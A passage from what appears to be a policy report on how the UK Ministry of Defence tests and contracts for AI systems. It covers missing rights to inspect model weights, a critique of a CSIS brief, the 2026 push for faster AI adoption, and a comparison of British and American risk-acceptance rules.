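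Contracts are another problem. Models can get worse as conditions change, so a system that tested well may fail six months later. JSP 936 requires continued monitoring, but CSIS finds that this requirement hasn't become concrete contract terms. The ministry's standard terms also weren't designed for training data or model weights, so a red team that needed to inspect the weights might discover that the ministry had never bought the right to see them. This would undermine the rule that bought-in AI must meet the same standards as AI developed inside the ministry, which a minister, Luke Pollard, is quoted as confirming in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025).

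Cooke's diagnosis is probably right, since the senior officers had already complained of inconsistent contract terms and too few experts. But her brief relies mainly on policy documents and gives no example of the ministry buying a bad system because it couldn't judge the system's quality. One of her remedies is to hire accredited companies to test systems independently of the suppliers. That would add capacity quickly, but the ministry would still need enough expertise to recognise a poor test.

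In June 2026, the defence secretary and the most senior military and civilian leaders called for much faster adoption of AI. The Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) promises to make the most advanced models available at all levels of secrecy as soon as possible. It also proposes, without a deadline, to explore ways to rapidly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task" with the AI Security Institute. The institute has relevant experience because it co-sponsored Gray Swan's contest.

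### Britain and the United States compared

In both countries, a person or committee must accept the risk that remains after testing. An American authorising official decides whether a particular system may run, while in Britain the risk rating determines how senior the decision-maker must be. The British approach makes it harder to leave a dangerous system to a junior official, but only if the rating is right. Britain's directive, JSP 936, also covers generative AI, which the main American testing manual excludes. Outside pressure is stronger in the United States, where Congress has set legal deadlines for AI assessment and security, whereas JSP 936 is a policy that the ministry can rewrite itself. Britain publishes a summary of its senior officers' statements, and the Pentagon publishes manuals and guides, but neither routinely releases its approval decisions or the results of attacks on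 its systems.
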